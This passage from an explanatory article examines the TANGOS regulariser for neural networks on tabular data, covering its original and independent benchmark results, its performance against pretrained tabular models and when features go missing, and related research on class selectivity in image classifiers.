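The difference exceeds the margins only in the first two rows, and in none of the four wins left out of the table. By the same standard, TANGOS clearly lost to the best alternative on three datasets. On one of them, a dataset about forest fires, input noise had an error of 1.201 and TANGOS had an error of 1.276.

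The paper calls the margins standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another. If they are standard deviations and the published errors are averages over the ten runs, the margins should be about a third as large, and four wins and five losses would then be clear.

This comparison puts TANGOS at a disadvantage because it picks the best of seven other methods for each dataset after the test results are known, which nobody could do in advance. The argument for TANGOS is therefore that it was consistent. It was usually near the top, while each of the other methods did badly on some datasets. However, TANGOS was tuned over six combinations of settings, while L1, L2, dropout and input noise had three each, which gave it a small advantage.

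### Adding TANGOS to other regularisers

People often use several regularisers together, so Jeffares and colleagues added TANGOS to each of the six others on all 20 datasets, which gives 120 comparisons. The error fell in 105, rose in 12 and stayed the same in 3. This is more consistent than the results for TANGOS alone, although the combinations again had more settings to choose from.

Combining TANGOS with L2 is especially relevant because a weight penalty stops the network from lowering the specialization term by merely rescaling its units. The combination had a lower error than TANGOS alone on 12 datasets and a higher error on 6. On hepatitis C, the error was 0.226 with L2 alone, 0.215 with TANGOS alone and 0.179 with both. On Boston house prices, however, adding L2 to TANGOS raised the error from 0.166 to 0.176. Since L2 also regularises in its own right, these results do not show how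 much of the gain comes from preventing this rescaling.

### Larger tables and a stronger network

A method that helps with 1,000 examples may not help with 100,000. Jeffares and colleagues tested TANGOS on Dionis, a table with 416,188 examples, using different shares of the training data. At every share, TANGOS had a higher average accuracy over six runs than both L2 and no regulariser. This is encouraging, but it is only one dataset.

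They also added TANGOS to FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables, and compared it with XGBoost and CatBoost. Both of these methods add decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Such boosted trees had long been the standard choice for tabular data. The table gives accuracy on two datasets, with 83,733 and 98,050 examples.

| Dataset | Settings | Transformer | With TANGOS | XGBoost | CatBoost |
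|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannis | Default | 71.4% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Jannis | Tuned | 72.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Higgs | Default | 72.1% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Higgs | Tuned | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 72.9% |

The gains on Jannis are several times larger than the variation between runs. Those on Higgs are about the same size as the variation, so they could be due to chance. With tuning, the transformer with TANGOS matched CatBoost on both datasets. Jeffares and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and do not claim that TANGOS makes neural networks better than boosted trees.

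### Independent benchmarks

All of the results above come from the researchers who invented TANGOS. A different group, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), tested it alongside other methods, more than 30 in total, in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets*. They used the TALENT benchmark, which has 200 classification datasets and 100 regression datasets. For each dataset, they gave every method 100 trials to find good settings, then trained it with the best settings from 15 random starting points.

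Ye and colleagues found that many newer designs, including several much more complicated ones, did no better than a well-tuned plain network. The methods that did well most consistently were boosted trees, two networks that look up similar training examples (TabR and ModernNCA), and RealMLP, a plain network with carefully chosen components and default settings. The study also lists the consistently strong methods for binary classification, multi-class classification and regression. TANGOS is on none of the three lists and the plain network is on the regression list, but this does not settle how the two compared.

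A smaller benchmark, *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), does compare them. It examines what happens when features go missing, but first ranks the models with all features present. It uses 12 datasets, four for each type of task, and takes TANGOS from Ye and colleagues' published software.

| Task | Models ranked | Plain network | TANGOS | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | 24 | 13th | 10th | 2nd |
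| Multi-class classification | 24 | 15th | 14th | 2nd |
| Regression | 20 | 9th | 5th | 1st |

TANGOS ranked above the plain network in all three groups, which is consistent with a small but real advantage. But ranks over four datasets are unreliable, and several other models rank between the two in only some of the groups, so the difference in accuracy may be tiny.

### Why the studies can reach different conclusions

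TANGOS appears to be a clear improvement in the original experiments, while TALENT suggests that improvements over a plain network are hard to find. Both results can hold because the studies differ in several ways that affect the size of the gain.

One difference is the amount of data. TALENT excludes datasets with fewer than 500 examples and includes some with over 100,000, whereas the main TANGOS experiments never used more than 1,000 examples. Networks overfit more easily on small datasets, so a regulariser has more room to help. The result on Dionis suggests that TANGOS can also help on large datasets, but Dionis is only one dataset, and TALENT contains many kinds of large dataset.

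Tuning probably matters more. In the main TANGOS experiments, the plain network had no regulariser apart from early stopping. TALENT used 100 trials to tune the plain network's size and learning rate, and such searches usually include dropout and a weight penalty. The fair comparison is therefore between TANGOS and a well-regularised network. In the original experiments, the median gain from TANGOS was 13% over the plain network but only 2.5% over a network with L2 regularisation.

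The measures of error also differ. For regression, Jeffares and colleagues report the mean squared error and Ye and colleagues its square root. Taking the root roughly halves small percentage differences, so a 10% reduction in squared error becomes a reduction of about 5%. For classification, the original experiments used negative log-likelihood and TALENT mainly used accuracy. A penalty on gradients can improve negative log-likelihood without changing accuracy, by making a classifier less certain of its wrong predictions. If the penalty raises the probability of the right class from 0.01 to 0.4 in a two-class problem, the negative log-likelihood on that example falls from 4.6 to 0.9, but the prediction is still wrong.

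Some of the gain in classification may therefore come from less overconfident predictions. This would help a doctor who relies on the probabilities, but an accuracy benchmark would not measure it. Reduced overconfidence cannot explain all of the gain, since TANGOS also raised accuracy on Dionis and Jannis.

### Pretrained models have changed the comparison

Pretrained tabular models, the general models mentioned earlier, have mostly overtaken even well-tuned plain networks on typical tables. They learn from large numbers of artificial tables and need no further training on a new table. Instead, they take its labelled rows as input along with the rows to predict.

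*Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on the 300 TALENT datasets. All nine pretrained models ranked ahead of all eight methods that train on each dataset separately. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Method | Pretrained | Average rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Yes | 3.99 |
| TabPFN-3 | Yes | 5.68 |
| TabSwift | Yes | 9.80 |
| ModernNCA, tuned | No | 10.85 |
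| CatBoost, tuned | No | 11.18 |
| RealMLP, tuned | No | 11.64 |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 13.80 |
| Plain network, tuned | No | 14.10 |

The tuned plain network came last, although the comparison includes only strong methods. A newer model widens the gap. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an average rank of 2.95 on 274 of the TALENT datasets, better than TabPFN-3's 4.48, though against a different group of competitors. On the classification datasets of another benchmark, TabArena, the new model needed about 2 seconds of preparation per 1,000 training rows, compared with about 2,900 seconds for tuning and combining RealMLP networks.

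Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena, a collection of harder datasets. Tuned ensembles of ordinary networks, trained on a single table, did best there on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also did best when the test data came from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Many of the datasets split by time are very large, so these results partly overlap. When the large tables were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on data split by group or by time.

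An improvement of a few per cent over L2 is therefore unlikely to make TANGOS the most accurate choice for small tables, which were the main focus of its original tests. It is more likely to be useful on very large tables, or when someone needs a network whose units people can examine.

### When features go missing

BeyondArena changes where the test examples come from, while Cheng and colleagues changed which features are available, as when a sensor breaks after a model is in use. They removed random features from the test data and replaced each with its average in the training data, or with its most common value if it was categorical. The table gives the change in accuracy for classification and in root mean squared error for regression, relative to the same model with all features present.

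| Task | Model | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Plain network | −2.4% | −6.2% | −10.7% | −18.5% |
| Binary classification | TANGOS | −2.6% | −6.9% | −12.1% | −20.3% |
| Multi-class classification | Plain network | −2.3% | −6.5% | −12.3% | −20.3% |
| Multi-class classification | TANGOS | −3.0% | −8.2% | −15.0% | −23.6% |
| Regression (error) | Plain network | +2.8% | +7.6% | +12.8% | +18.4% |
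| Regression (error) | TANGOS | +3.8% | +10.9% | +19.6% | +29.4% |

TANGOS lost more accuracy than the plain network in every case, but it started from a better position and so had more to lose. NODE, a network that imitates decision trees, lost only 3.1% in binary classification with 40% of the features missing, but it had ranked 22nd of 24 with all of them present. Users care about the accuracy that remains. TANGOS still ranked ahead of the plain network in all three groups with up to 40% of the features missing. With 80% missing, it ranked ahead only in regression.

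Separate units need not change how much a missing feature harms the prediction. The missing feature disturbs only one unit, but the prediction depends on the feature's total effect on the output, which can be the same whether one unit or several use it. For example, the two networks that predicted x₁ + x₂ in the discussion of diversity, one with separate units and one with duplicate units, would make exactly the same mistake if x₂ were missing. Confining the damage to one unit would help only if a later layer could detect the faulty unit and exclude its output.

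Sparsity can hurt, however, if it makes the whole network use fewer features. Suppose that the quantity to predict has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that two features each measure it with an independent error of variance 0.1. One network averages the two features, and the other uses only x₁. A missing feature becomes 0, its average. The expected squared errors are:

| Network | Nothing missing | x₁ missing | x₂ missing |
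|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| x₁ only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the two features are equally likely to go missing, the average error is 0.275 for the first network and 0.55 for the second. Dropping a redundant feature therefore doubles the error, whereas using separate units does not increase it if the next layer averages them. TANGOS may lead networks to drop such features, since L1 penalties tend to favour the slightly better of two similar inputs. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many features each network used, so we cannot tell from their results whether this is the explanation or whether, more simply, a better model has more accuracy to lose.

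Their results also provide little evidence about other shifts. The tumour slides from a new hospital, for instance, had no missing pixels but looked different. In such cases, a network with separate units may do better or worse depending on which features it relies on.

### What it costs to force units to specialise

Jeffares and colleagues chose the penalty strength that predicted best on held-out data, so their results show how much a well-chosen penalty helps. Strong constraints can have large drawbacks that these results don't measure. The digit checklists became readable but fell below 80% accuracy, and the weight-sparse language models need at least 100 times as much computation.

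Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured the cost of a different kind of specialisation in image classifiers. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of images than to the others. Let μ_max be the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average activation on all the other classes. The selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

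The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit whose average activation is 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. During training, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average index in the hidden layers, and they repeated each experiment 20 times.

Earlier studies mostly switched off selective units in trained networks and measured the drop in performance. This shows how much a network depends on units it has already learned to use, though the result can be misleading if other units duplicate them. Changing selectivity during training tests whether a network needs selective units at all.

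Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the average selectivity index could fall by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, lowered accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

A network might have kept its selectivity by moving it from single units to weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this and found that selectivity had mostly fallen in the combinations too. However, a network can lower the index without changing what the next layer computes. Adding 7 to every activation of the unit above changes its averages to 10 and 8 and its index to 0.11, and the next layer can subtract the 7 again. A ReLU unit can do this only by staying active on nearly every image, so it loses most of its non-linearity.

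Class selectivity differs from attribution sparsity because it describes how a unit's output relates to the answer, while attribution sparsity describes how the output depends on the input. A unit can have either without the other:

| Unit | Features it uses | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's age, when ill and healthy patients have the same average age | 1 | 0 |
| A weighted sum of 40 blood tests, followed by a ReLU, that is positive only for ill patients | 40 | 1 |

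TANGOS would favour the first unit, and a reward for class selectivity would favour the second. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments are therefore not evidence that sparse attributions reduce accuracy, though they do show that a kind of specialisation that makes units easy to describe can make a network worse.

There is also a reason to expect class selectivity to reduce accuracy more than an attribution penalty does. The early layers of ResNet18 have 64 units each, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If every unit in such a layer responded to only one class, the layer could not distinguish between the remaining classes, of which there would be at least 136. Units that detect edges or patches of colour are more useful at that stage because they help to recognise many classes. An attribution penalty allows such units, since a unit that depends on a few neighbouring pixels can still contribute to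 recognising every class.
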